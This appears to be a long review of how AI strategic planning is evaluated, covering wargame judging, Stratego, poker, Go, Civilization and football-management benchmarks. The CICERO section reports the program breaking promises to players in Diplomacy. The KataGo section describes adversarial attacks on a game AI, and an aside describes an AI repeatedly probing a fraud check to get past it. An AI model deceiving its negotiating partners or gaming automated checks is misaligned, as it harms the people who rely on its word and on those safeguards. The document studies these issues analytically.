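The judges' stated confidence didn't help predict which outcomes would differ from the rulebook's. They could answer "not sure", but in 1,511 rulings none of them reported confidence low enough to count as unsure. A wide spread between their estimates didn't predict these differences either.

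Some of the exercise's published conclusions were also much more fragile than others. The conclusion that the next generation of AI agents would take up its predecessors' work rested on just 15 rulings. It held in six of the nine games under the rulebook and all nine under the panel, and rerunning a judge changed that count every time. A conclusion that rested on 190 rulings held in all nine games in every adjudicator's first run, and dropped to eight in only one of the repeats. Epstein recommends that evaluators publish the number of rulings behind each conclusion, which they can count from records they already keep.

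Noise in the judge's verdicts also increases the number of games needed. Suppose an AI would win 60% of its games if the judge made no errors, and a second run of the judge would change 15% of the verdicts. If the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, each verdict is wrong about 8% of the time. The AI will then appear to win a little over 58% of its games, and the evaluator will need about 280 games instead of 190 to show that it is better. But extra games can't correct for a judge that consistently prefers one side's writing style.

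The experiment doesn't show which rulings were right, as Epstein makes clear, because no human panel ruled on the same actions. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and he ran the test on an exercise from his own organisation. Unsurprisingly, a judge tied to a rulebook rules more consistently. The rulebook would be a poor choice for a real contest because it sets an easier target the more confident a player claims to be. A claimed chance of 95% lowers the target from 9 to 2. Scripted players couldn't exploit this, but people and AI models playing to win soon would.

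### AI analysis in Global 21

Scoring a large wargame also involves working out which decisions mattered. For Global 21, the analysts fed records of play into MAGE, an AI system from the Air Force Wargaming Institute, and asked it for key findings. They kept its findings separate from their own, then compared the two. Compton and colleagues conclude that the AI tools were better at describing the game than at judging what was important in it. They give no figures for the comparison, so their conclusion is the opinion of experienced practitioners rather than a measurement.

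Their explanation is still convincing. A tool might record that a ship sank without linking the loss to the weakness it exposed several turns later, when the enemy responded. Planning against an opponent consists largely of such connections, and a judge who misses them will tend to reward plans for early successes.

The records caused part of the trouble. Adjudicators used different names for the same ships when describing the same engagement, and evidence about a single decision could be split between a slide, a spreadsheet and an observer's notes. Compton and colleagues limit their findings to the tools they could use on a secure network with these flawed records, so newer models with better records might do considerably better.

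Credit for a result was also hard to assign. The simulation software needed exact courses, speeds and salvo sizes, which commanders at that level don't normally choose, so a small group of players called the Battle Watch made those decisions while the simulation ran. Analysts then had to separate the Battle Watch's choices from those of the commanders and their staffs. The same problem will arise when an AI writes a plan and software or junior officers carry it out, because the result will depend on how well they do so as well as on the plan.

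Compton and colleagues recommend giving every unit one name that everybody uses, and recording each decision with its time, the player's stated reason and the outcome. With such a record, an evaluator could have a second panel judge the same game without bringing back 700 people to replay it.

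## Specialised game systems against the best human players

Systems trained for a single game have given the clearest comparisons with top human players, most recently in Stratego, a two-player wargame. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board. When one piece attacks another, both players see what the two pieces are, and the lower-ranking one usually leaves the board. Capturing the opponent's Flag wins the game.

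The program Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The match took place in July 2025, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026). Sokota and colleagues, who built the program, published the result in *Nature* at the end of September 2026.

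AI took longer to master Stratego than poker because Stratego has far more hidden information. In Texas hold'em, an opponent can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards, few enough for a program to consider each one. A Stratego player's pieces can stand in more than 10³³ arrangements. Bluffing adds to the difficulty. Gabriele Farina, the paper's senior author, told Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, that each bluff is worth less the more often a player bluffs.

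### How Ataraxos chooses a move

Ataraxos learned by self-play, without any human games. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them.

In games with hidden information, self-play can cycle between strategies. A program that plays rock too often in rock-paper-scissors learns to answer itself with paper, then scissors, then rock again, and may never settle on playing each a third of the time. Sokota and colleagues reduced this cycling by penalising the program for moving away from random play and limiting how much each update could change its choices. They began with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduced both. When they reduced the penalty too fast, the program improved quickly at first but became predictable and often easy to exploit.

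The researchers then trained a third network to guess the hidden pieces. In self-play the computer has access to both sides' pieces, so it can check every guess. The network's input includes, for example, which pieces have fled from a threat and which have passed up a chance to attack. The network produces complete arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, and produces the likelier ones more often.

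During a match, Ataraxos uses these guesses to sample possible arrangements and search for a move. It tries each candidate move on the sampled arrangements, playing on for up to 40 moves with its own network choosing for both sides, then averages its estimates of the positions it reaches. Suppose it is considering an attack on an unknown piece that is weaker than the attacker in 70% of the sampled arrangements. If its chance of winning the game is 60% after a successful attack and 30% after a failed one, attacking is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51. If waiting is worth 0.48, the search makes an attack more likely. Ataraxos still draws its final move at random from the adjusted probabilities, to avoid giving the opponent a pattern to read.

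Adding search to the networks raises their rating by 123 Elo points, enough for an expected score of 67% against a previously equal opponent. When the researchers replaced the trained guesses with ones that assumed a randomly moving opponent, the rating fell by about 70 points, although the margins of error overlap slightly.

During the search, a second penalty keeps Ataraxos close to the choices its network would have made without searching. Another test removed this penalty, and the rating fell to about 360 points below that of the networks with no search. The search had found moves that beat the copy of Ataraxos standing in for the opponent but failed against other opponents. Searching can therefore make a planner play worse if its model of the opponent is wrong.

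Forty moves is also a small part of a Stratego game. The training run covered 208 billion moves and 163 million finished games, or nearly 1,300 moves a game, though aimless play early in training may have raised the average. Ataraxos therefore doesn't plan a whole game in advance. It accounts for play beyond each short search by using its network's estimate of who is winning at the end of that search. The estimate seems to be good, since players who studied its games praised its long-term positional play.

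### The conditions of the match

Sokota and colleagues gave Niemeijer much of what a fair comparison requires. They spread the games over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare. Each player had 15 minutes plus three seconds per move, the usual limit on the website where they played. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, for a total of $1,300.

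They also told Niemeijer that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness in one game and use it in the next. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. Ataraxos averaged 1.26 seconds a move, faster than people play, but both sides had the same clock and Niemeijer was used to it.

Because one champion is a small sample of the profession, the researchers also let people at the 2025 World Championship play the program, and it won 38 of 40 games. These were demonstration games against whoever wanted to play, so they are better evidence that the program handles different styles of play than that it beats top players.

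A separate version for Barrage, a faster variant with eight pieces a side, played 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. Without search, it beat Niemeijer, who is also ranked first at Barrage, 26 games to 21 with 3 draws, a margin too small to rule out an even match. With search, it beat him 31 to 14 with 5 draws, although he had already had 50 games to study its setups.

Training the main Stratego program cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. The self-play took a week on 16 advanced chips, and training the network that predicts hidden pieces took four days on four chips. The cost was low largely because a purpose-built simulator plays thousands of games in parallel.

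### Earlier systems

DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, did not search ahead during play. DeepMind (2022) presented it as an advance towards systems that can act with limited information about other people. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon. But Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had left the site by then, and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program. They had no reason to look for weaknesses specific to machines, or to expect a trick to work twice. At the 2023 World Championship, where its opponents did know, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9. Most of the highest-ranked players it met beat it, including Niemeijer.

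This criticism comes from the builders of a rival program, but the 2023 record supports it. They asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, and DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works. They estimate that DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million to train, based partly on how long one of its creators remembers the training taking.

Pluribus, a poker program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, faced stronger opposition. In the first test, 13 professionals, each with more than $1 million in winnings, took turns playing against it over 12 days and 10,000 hands. In the second, two other professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of the program. After correction for luck, Pluribus's win in the first test was only just statistically significant. The win is good evidence of skill at bluffing and inference, but little evidence of long-term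 planning, because every player started each hand with the same number of chips.

StarCraft II comes closer to a test of long-term planning, because players gather resources, build bases and scout an opponent they mostly can't see. In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat each of two professionals five games to nil, though one of them was playing a race he didn't specialise in. AlphaStar could take in every visible part of the map at once, whereas people have to move a camera. In January 2019 one of the professionals, Grzegorz Komincz, beat a version that had to use the camera.

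DeepMind then limited how fast AlphaStar could act and entered it anonymously on the game's public ladder in Europe. It rated above 99.8% of ranked players with all three of the game's races. This was a broader test than ten games against two people, but it did not show how AlphaStar would have done against the remaining 0.2%. As with DeepNash on Gravon, anonymity kept its opponents from preparing for it.

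### CICERO and the dispute over deception

Meta's program CICERO played Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. In 2022 Meta entered it anonymously in an online league, where it played 40 games with 82 people and had five minutes for each round of negotiation. It finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. According to Clubic, its creators described it as human-level rather than clearly better than the best specialists.

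CICERO combined a planning system with a language model. The planner used the position and the messages so far to predict what each player would do. It then chose a move for CICERO and a desired move for the player it was messaging, and the language model wrote messages to fit those moves. Filters removed messages that made no sense or seemed likely to hurt CICERO's position. As replies came in, the planner updated its predictions and could change the moves it had chosen.

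Meta said it had trained CICERO to be largely honest and helpful, and never to backstab intentionally. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2023), citing records of its games. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England in the North Sea. It then promised England protection there, and told Germany once England believed the promise.

Many of CICERO's broken promises may have been honest when it made them, since its planner could change course afterwards. This explanation fits the North Sea promise much less well, because the agreement with Germany came first. Guinness, in *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*, reports that DeepNash's creators thought "deception" and "bluff" might refer to mental states their program couldn't have. But the danger to England's fleet was the same whether or not CICERO had such states.

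An evaluator can distinguish deception from a later change of plan by recording the program's planned move whenever it sends a message. If the message contradicts the plan, the program is misleading people as part of its strategy. If the message matches the plan but the plan changes later, the program's messages are still unreliable, which is a good reason not to depend on it.

### The attacks on KataGo

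Go players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture a group of the opponent's stones by completely enclosing it. Programs have outplayed the best human players for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes an attacking program trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and rewarded for beating it. The attacker could also query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position. It first learned to induce KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without search, and training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

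The researchers blocked the trick with a rule about passing and trained a new attacker. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captured the whole ring without KataGo recognising the danger. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. Human experts could also learn the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

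KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the improved versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), along with their own defence, in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The table gives the results of attacks on several versions. KataGo gets stronger the more positions it searches per move, and the December 2023 version needed only about 64 to be superhuman.

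| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Tricking KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on further attacks | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
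| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences stopped nearly all the attacks that KataGo had trained against, and new attackers usually won less often when KataGo searched more. But 42% is a remarkable score for a program that amateurs can beat. Tseng and colleagues also rebuilt KataGo with a different type of neural network, and the ring attack beat that too. They suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program that only plays its equal may never explore the positions it evaluates wrongly.

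A beginner can learn to defend against the ring from a short explanation, but KataGo was trained on many examples and still lost to slightly different rings. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) describes research on a simpler case, the matchstick game Nim, whose best move is known in every position. There too, the researchers concluded that learning patterns isn't enough, and that more abstract representations might help.

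The danger for a planner facing motivated opponents is that a weakness takes a lot of work to find but very little to use. In the chain of twenty steps, the chance of recovering from a failure, *r*, is close to zero for a program that makes the same mistake after every defeat. If the developer found such a mistake by practising against its own copy of the AI, a bank could use it too.

An AI can also exploit this kind of weakness in other systems. An automated fraud check that responds the same way every time is vulnerable in the way KataGo was, and an AI that can test it thousands of times might get past it without much strategic skill.

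The attacks also limit what Ataraxos's victory proves. Niemeijer had 20 games to find a weakness, while an attacking program can play millions. Sokota and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could attack Ataraxos in the same way. Until then, the match shows that Ataraxos can beat an excellent player who has three weeks to study it, which is still stronger evidence than most AI evaluations provide.

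### What does not carry over from the games

Shevlane and colleagues define long-horizon planning as requiring a model to plan in new settings without much trial and error. These systems fall far short of that condition. Ataraxos played 163 million practice games, which would take a person more than 9,000 years of continuous play at half an hour a game.

Sokota and colleagues also used the same techniques for Barrage, the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*. In Hanabi and *dou dizhu*, the resulting programs set new records for AI. The techniques transfer from one game to another, but each game needed its own training, and the Stratego program can't play Hanabi.

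Fixed rules help make this practice possible. A Stratego program always has a complete list of its legal moves, and its opponent can't add a new type of piece. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play systems in simple poker and other small games against an adversary that took away some of their legal moves. In one family of poker games, the adversary's advantage over removing moves at random grew from 2.2 times in a version with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. Further training did not restore the systems' performance. People trying to stop an AI would similarly take away its options by closing its accounts or cutting off its servers.

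Self-play also supplies a convincing opponent in Stratego only because both sides have the same pieces and the same goal. American and Vanguard had different resources, and a program that played both sides of the Dallas contest would be practising against its own model of how an airline behaves. If that model were wrong, more practice would tailor its plans more closely to the wrong opponent, as happened when Ataraxos searched without its penalty. The network that guesses hidden pieces would have a similar problem, since outside a game nobody reveals afterwards what the opponent was hiding, so the guesses could not be checked.

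The goal is also fixed, because capturing the Flag always wins, however many pieces the player loses. An airline has to decide how much money it is willing to lose to drive out a rival, and may change its mind if the government sues. After a defeat, a game program starts again with all its pieces, but a bankrupt company doesn't get back everything it lost.

Sokota and colleagues say their results bring practical AI within reach for strategic problems, but they limit this claim to problems that have fast, accurate simulators. Zewe mentions military manoeuvres, business negotiations and cybersecurity as possible uses, which vary greatly in how well they can be simulated. Nobody has an accurate simulator of how a particular executive will respond to an offer. Military simulators exist, but their accuracy depends on their assumptions about the enemy.

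Cybersecurity is the exception to worry about, because an attacker can often copy the software it wants to break into, attack the copy, reset it and try again. This gives it much of the practice that Stratego allows. But the copy doesn't include the people who would notice the intrusion and respond, so the attacker would still have to plan against them without rehearsal.

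## General-purpose models in long strategy games and simulated businesses

Unlike Ataraxos, a general-purpose model usually gets no practice games. Its training data may include a great deal about the game, but it has to play from a written description of the position, a list of possible actions and any notes the harness lets it keep. Playing this way is much closer to long-horizon planning as Shevlane and colleagues define it.

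The Civilization computer games test strategic planning over hundreds of turns. Each player founds cities, researches technologies, trades, makes alliances and fights wars. A player can win through conquest, science, culture or diplomacy, so a rival with a small army may still be about to win. Two separate teams have built benchmarks called CivBench, one using Civilization V and the other Civilization VI.

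### Setting the strategy in Civilization V

*CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves only the large decisions to the model. Each turn, the model reads a report on the game and can change the kind of victory it is pursuing, the technology it is researching, its policies and its attitude to each rival. It can also adjust 34 weights that control how much the game's built-in AI favours actions such as attacking, founding cities or earning gold. The built-in AI then moves the armies and runs the cities. A model that handles individual units badly can therefore still do well if it chooses a good strategy. But it has to guess what an attack weight of 75 will do, so a poor result might be due to the controls rather than the model's strategy.

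The researchers ran 307 games with eight players each, none of them human. Seven models took part, each with two harnesses, and the built-in AI's strategy module filled the remaining seats.

An eight-player game produces only one winner, so even 307 games give little information about each model. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate every player's chance of winning from the state of the game on each turn. They average a player's estimates over the game, giving later turns more weight, and divide the result by the strongest player's average. Suppose the network gives a player a 10% chance a quarter of the way through, 20% at halfway and 60% on the last turn. Using only these three turns, the weighted average is

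(0.25 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% + 1 × 60%) / (0.25 + 0.5 + 1) ≈ 41%

If the strongest player averages 50%, this player's standing is about 0.83. The researchers adjust the standings for the advantages of particular civilisations and convert the results into Elo ratings.

The network predicts somewhat better than guesswork. Its average squared error is 0.079, compared with 0.109 for always giving all eight players an equal chance of winning. The game's own score is nearly as accurate overall (0.088), but it is a poor predictor when a player wins by means other than conquest.

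The measure may still underrate patient players, because someone who prepares quietly and wins late will look weak for most of the game. In 146 of the 551 games used to build the measure, the eventual winner didn't have the best standing, and the researchers had to correct the standings to put them first. The network also made little use of military information, even for conquests, because a snapshot of one turn doesn't show how a campaign is going.

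The built-in AI's rating is fixed at 1500. Kimi K2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen 3.5 and MiniMax M2.5, each with its better harness, rated between 1491 and 1503, too close to 1500 to distinguish them from the built-in AI. A player that chose technologies and policies at random and left the weights neutral rated 1339, which implies an expected score of about 28% against the built-in AI. Volunteers have worked on the built-in AI for more than ten years, so matching its strategy with minimal instructions is a respectable result. No human players were rated, however, so the ratings can't be compared with human skill.

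### Playing every move in Civilization VI

*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) had the model make every decision in a game of Civilization, including how to move each unit. The model acted through 76 software tools, which it called thousands of times per game. A game took two to eight hours and cost $31 to $229 in fees. A person playing Civilization can see the map, the scores and the state of the army at a glance, but the model received only the information it requested through the tools. All the models were given the same playbook of advice, more than 200 lines long, and kept a diary in which they planned the next five to ten turns.

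Claude Opus 4.6 won two of its eight games against the built-in opponents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won one of six. GPT-5.4 lost all eight of its games, and Kimi K2.5 lost its only one. All three wins came through science on the easiest setting. On a second map, where conquest is the only way to win, the models lost all four games.

These games are too few to rank the models. It is also hard to say how bad three wins in 23 is, because the model has to beat several rivals at once and the researchers didn't have a person or a simple script play in its place for comparison. Their records of what each model looked at and planned are more informative than the results.

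### Running a football club for twenty years

In simulated businesses, models manage customers, staff and money instead of armies. In Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine for months of simulated time. A competitive version puts three models in one market. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *FM-Bench* that Andon Labs has documented the competitive version only on a leaderboard page and has not released the software, which makes the results hard to check.

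Their own benchmark gives each model a football club to run for 20 simulated years. The league's 16 clubs start with the same budget and choose 25 players each. The simulation pauses about 19 times a season to let the model look things up, bid for players, negotiate contracts, invest in facilities and pick the team. Nobody sees a player's true ability, and each scout's reports have a permanent bias. A selling club raises its secret asking price after every rejected bid. If the board fires the model or its club goes bankrupt, the model can restart up to three times, but each restart reduces the final score by a fifth.

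Every model uses the same harness, which starts a new conversation at each stop and provides a summary of recent events and a notebook the model has written. If the model doesn't record its reason for buying a player in the notebook, that reason won't be available to it the next year.

The final score adds up honours, growth in the club's value and the value of the squad. The honours part is

18 × ln(1 + *H*/60)

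where *H* is the total of honours points and a championship earns 100. The first championship adds nearly 18 points to the final score, the tenth fewer than 2, and the twentieth fewer than 1. A club that wins a few titles and grows steadily can therefore outscore one that wins many titles and neglects its finances.

Fifteen models each played three worlds alone against scripted clubs. All fifteen and a simple script then played in one shared league. The table shows selected results.

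| Manager | Alone, against scripted clubs | In the shared league |
|---|---|---|
| Script that can see the hidden information | 95.5 | did not play |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.9 | 76.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.5 | 39.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.4 | 47.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 83.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.2 | 52.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.0 | 28.4 |
| Best of six people | 74.6 | did not play |
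| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.6 | 0.2 |
| Second-best of six people | 60.0 | did not play |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.9 | 0.8 |
| Simple script | 17.1 | 0.1 |

Claude Fable 5's scores varied by about 5 points from world to world, so its lead over Kimi K2.6 in the first column means little. The long horizon matters more, because early rankings can differ greatly from final ones. In one of the three worlds, the rank correlation between the models' five-year and final standings was only 0.19. DeepSeek V4 Pro led that world after five and ten years but finished twelfth, so a cheaper five-year test would have put the wrong model first there.

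The six people were not professionals, and none had played the game before. Four ran out of restarts between the eighth and thirteenth years. The best player took ten hours, or about a minute and a half per stop, and finished level with Gemini 3.5 Flash. These results are a baseline for beginners, and a fair professional baseline would need people who run clubs or companies and have practised the game.

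Most of the models clearly play this game better than a novice does on a first attempt. How they would compare with a practised expert is unknown, although Claude Fable 5 came within 5 points of a script that had access to every player's true ability and every seller's price. The script doesn't play optimally, but an expert without that information might struggle to do much better.

### Fifteen models in one league

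In the shared league, when one model signs a player, the others can't. Every model scored lower than it had alone. Claude Fable 5 won again, by a wider margin, but the rest of the order changed a lot. Kimi K2.6 fell from second to ninth, while Muse Spark 1.1 rose from fifth to second. The rank correlation between the models' solo and shared results is about 0.58. Some of the change is probably luck, since Wang and colleagues ran the shared league only once.

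Against scripted opponents, the best runs won the championship year after year. In the shared league, ten different models won it, and the champion kept the title in only two of 19 seasons. Wang and colleagues attribute the turnover to rivals bidding away the leader's talent. That may well happen, but chance would produce the same pattern. If ten equal clubs drew lots for the title each year, the champion would keep it about twice in 19 seasons. A better test would be whether rivals bid more for the champion's players than for other clubs' players.

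The evidence that Claude Fable 5 adjusted to its opponents is clearer. It made about 0.5 transfer bids a season against the scripts and 4.6 against other models. It won only four championships in the shared league but came first overall because it built up its club's value over the 20 years.

### Rivals that nobody checked

The models playing Civilization VI could call one tool to check how close each rival was to winning. The recommended interval in their playbook was 20 turns, but they checked every 30 to 75 turns.

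In all 20 defeats, the tool would have revealed a rival's threat at least 20 turns before the end, but in eight of them the model never called it during those last 20 turns. A model that checks every 30 turns, regardless of danger, has a 67% chance (20/30) of checking within a given 20-turn period, and one that checks every 75 turns has a 27% chance. The models checked in 12 of the 20 defeats, or 60%, which is between those two figures, so they seem to have checked no more often when they were in danger. Andrews and colleagues also found that monitoring in general did not increase towards the end of the game.

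More frequent checks might not have prevented those defeats, and the researchers make no claim either way. In the 12 other defeats, the model did check, but perhaps 20 turns was too late to stop the rival or the model didn't respond well.

In Civilization V, Claude Sonnet 4.5 neglected a rival that was another version of itself. It spent 65% to 78% of its time pursuing a scientific victory, depending on the harness. Both versions committed heavily to science in nearly 90% of their 28 games and so reduced each other's chances. Similar neglect may also help explain the poor results in the free-for-alls of *RTSGameBench*.

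### Plans that nobody carried out

Andrews and colleagues took 142 commitments from the models' diaries in Civilization VI and checked whether the models had kept them within ten turns. The commitments they didn't keep included "Found second city" and "Check victory progress". With partly kept commitments counted as half, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 48%, GPT-5.4 63% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 66%. After 20 turns, the models had still done nothing about more than a quarter of the commitments.

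Another model did most of the checking, but it agreed with a human on 92 of a sample of 100. The larger problem is that a good planner also drops plans when circumstances change, and this measure doesn't distinguish that from a failure to follow through. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the smallest share of its plans and had the most wins. We also don't know what share of their plans human players carry out, and it may not be very high.

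In the tenth year of FM-Bench's shared league, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in its notebook that it should spend its idle cash on better players. In the nineteenth year it wrote that its reserves counted for less than their full value and should be spent on young players. It still finished with about 2.1 billion credits unspent. This case is harder to excuse because the two notes recommend much the same thing, and nothing suggests that the model changed its plan.

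The same gap between reasoning and action appears in poker, where a hand takes only minutes. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had eight models play two simple forms of the game against specialised programs. The models and programs played each set of 50 deals twice, swapping seats the second time. The "professional" in the comparison is not a human player but a set of 20 pieces of reasoning that the researchers prepared in a professional's style.

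At Limit Texas Hold'em, all eight models lost to the strongest program, by 57 to 324 chips over 100 games. A player can win or lose up to 99 chips in a single game, so the smaller losses could be bad luck. The models' reasoning gives clearer evidence of mistakes. With a ten and a three, the small model Qwen2.5-3B correctly concluded that it should fold, but then raised. GPT-4o misjudged a king and a ten as weak, although that hand wins about 60% of the time.

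These models date from 2024 and 2025, and judging by Shadarevian and colleagues' results, newer ones are probably much better at short card games. Models' failure to act on their own reasoning seems to have lasted longer in games where they can delay the action. A model running a club with idle cash can always put off buying until next season, while a model playing poker has to bet immediately.

### Changing course

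In Civilization V, most models changed the kind of victory they were pursuing two to six times a game, usually when their estimated chance of winning was well below one in eight. The built-in AI changed about 20 times. Chen and colleagues describe the models as mainly reactive, but few changes alone are not a sign of weakness, because a player who is winning has little reason to change and the best models rated as high as the built-in AI with far fewer changes. A model that keeps returning to a plan that doesn't suit it is more worrying. MiniMax M2.5 usually pursued a cultural victory, but with the simpler harness it had its best results when it pursued a diplomatic one, a finding based on only 15 games.

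Gemini 3 Flash showed the opposite fault in the shared football league. It led the table after five years, but its board later fired it twice and it finished thirteenth. It made 452 transfer offers, compared with Claude Fable 5's 91. It also started its notebook again with each crisis, while Claude Fable 5 kept one plan for 20 years and revised it.

Wang and colleagues measured how similar each model's notebook was from the end of one season to the end of the next, where 1 means identical. GPT-5.6 Sol's notebook scored 0.91. It mostly grew, so the current position got lost among old entries. Claude Sonnet 5's scored 0.20 and changed so completely that no plan lasted long enough to carry out. Claude Fable 5's scored 0.39, but a score between these extremes does not by itself indicate the right balance, since Claude Haiku 4.5's scored 0.31 and that model came last when playing alone.

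Good managers also stopped making investments that pay off slowly as the end approached. Claude Fable 5 cut its spending decisions on facilities and youth training from 2.4 a season to 0.8 in the last four years, while Gemini 3.5 Flash was still building in year 19. Of the behaviours Wang and colleagues examined, late investment had the strongest rank correlation with final score (−0.58), followed by idle cash (−0.50) and renewing contracts early (0.45). With 15 models, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.52 to pass the usual significance test, and the researchers tried several measures, so these results are promising but not firm. Knowing when to stop investing is also partly a game skill, because there is seldom a known last day outside a game.

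### Paying whatever the other side asks

One mid-ranking model in FM-Bench let a simulated footballer talk his wages up from 12 million credits a year to 14, then 17, then 18. It accepted each demand at face value because it couldn't judge what he was worth. The model went bankrupt with wages higher than its revenue. The footballer was following rules in the software, but a person who noticed that the model gave way every time would have kept asking for more.

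The models were no better at buying. Suppose a club secretly wants 20 million for a player and raises its price by 0.3 million after each rejected bid. A buyer who starts at 15 million and goes up by 0.5 million each time closes the gap by only 0.2 million per bid. The buyer succeeds on the 26th bid and pays 27.5 million, when an opening offer of 20 million would have been enough.

The numbers in that example are invented, but the typical model needed 30 offers for each player it signed. Claude Fable 5 needed nine and Gemini 3.5 Flash 73. The script with the hidden information needed only one, which is an unfair standard because it could see the price. But the models failed to learn the sellers' limits even after hundreds of rejections over 20 years. Working out what the other side will accept is a large part of opponent modelling, and a planner who can't do it is at a disadvantage in every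 negotiation.

### Doing too little

*FromPitch2Board* (Zang, 2026) uses a different football simulator to test what happens when a model's job grows. As a coach, the model picks the team and its tactics. The recruiter role adds scouting and buying players, and the manager role adds selling players and controlling the budgets. Each run lasts a season, with some 40 to 50 decisions, and the model is compared with a simple rule-based manager rather than a person.

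GPT-5.6 averaged 46.1 league points a season as a coach, 58.1 as a recruiter who could also buy players, and 46.8 as a full manager. As a manager it mostly stopped acting, doing nothing in 57.9% of its decisions, compared with 1.1% as a recruiter. None of its actions were invalid, so it had not lost control of the software. A manager receives more offers that are reasonable to ignore, which could explain part of the rise in inaction, but GPT-5.6 also made fewer bids, 1.3 a season instead of 5.9. It saved money on wages and transfers, but the squad lost about as much value, so the club was no richer.

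The other three models, Claude Opus 5 and two from DeepSeek, did at least as well relative to the rule-based manager when they did the whole job as when they only coached. GPT-5.6 would have ranked first if all four had been tested only as coaches.

### What better harnesses and newer models have fixed

GPT-5.6's passivity may come as much from the harness as from the model. In Zang's main comparison, it ran only in a harness that allowed one action at a time and kept no memory. FM-Bench lets a model keep notes and take any number of actions at each stop. There, two GPT-5.6 models had full control of a club for 20 years and came third and fourth when playing alone. The games also differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it would be rash to conclude that the model is inherently passive.

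Zang ran the two DeepSeek models in four harnesses. Moving DeepSeek Flash from the harness without memory to any of the other three raised its score as a manager by 0.35 to 0.48 standard deviations of the rule-based manager's results. DeepSeek Pro also gained, though that result is less certain. Swapping the models within the same harness changed the score by less than 0.1 standard deviations, so the harness mattered more than the model, at least for this pair.

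A harness that improves one model's play can worsen another's. In Civilization V, Chen and colleagues had a weaker model summarise the military, economic and diplomatic news for the model playing the game. The summaries raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 67 Elo points and Qwen 3.5's by 75, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 99.

Reaching the end of a long run is no longer the main difficulty. In early development runs of the Civilization VI benchmark, which used very basic software, only four of 19 games reached a natural end. Andrews and colleagues then built a proper harness, but their results count only completed games, so the two sets of runs aren't strictly comparable. In FM-Bench, all 15 models completed all 20 years when playing alone, some after restarts, while the simple scripts mostly didn't.

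Neglect of rivals should be easy to reduce. The harness could check every rival's progress every 20 turns and show the model the result. Andrews and colleagues suggest something like this but haven't tested it. This would address the eight defeats in which the model never checked its rivals' progress, but not the 12 in which it did. Because a developer could add such a feature quickly, missed checks are poor evidence that a model will remain a weak planner.

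Outside calculators can also make up for a model's bad arithmetic. Dai and colleagues first trained a model to play poker using examples of expert reasoning and rewards for good moves, which improved its style more than its play. They report much better results after teaching it to consult a poker solver. The solver works because poker has fixed rules and known odds, which most business decisions lack.

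The newer models' remaining failures are in judgement over long periods. In August 2026, all 15 models were weak at finding a seller's price. In Zang's simulator, a ten-year run using DeepSeek Pro and one of the better harnesses peaked in the third year, though this is a single configuration.

Tools might help here as well. One strength Wang and colleagues saw in their human players was building an outside aid to track what the game didn't show. The models had only the benchmark's 26 tools and their own notebooks, and the rules didn't allow anyone to build them a better harness.

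## AI in crisis wargames and business strategy

Crisis wargames and business decisions are closer to professional work than Civilization or a simulated football league, but they often have no clear measure of success. Many researchers so record how models behave, such as how often they open fire, rather than how well they plan. The two are easy to confuse, but a president who avoids a war may have planned well or may have given the other side everything it wanted, and the number of missiles fired would be the same in both cases.

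### Experts and models in a Taiwan Strait crisis

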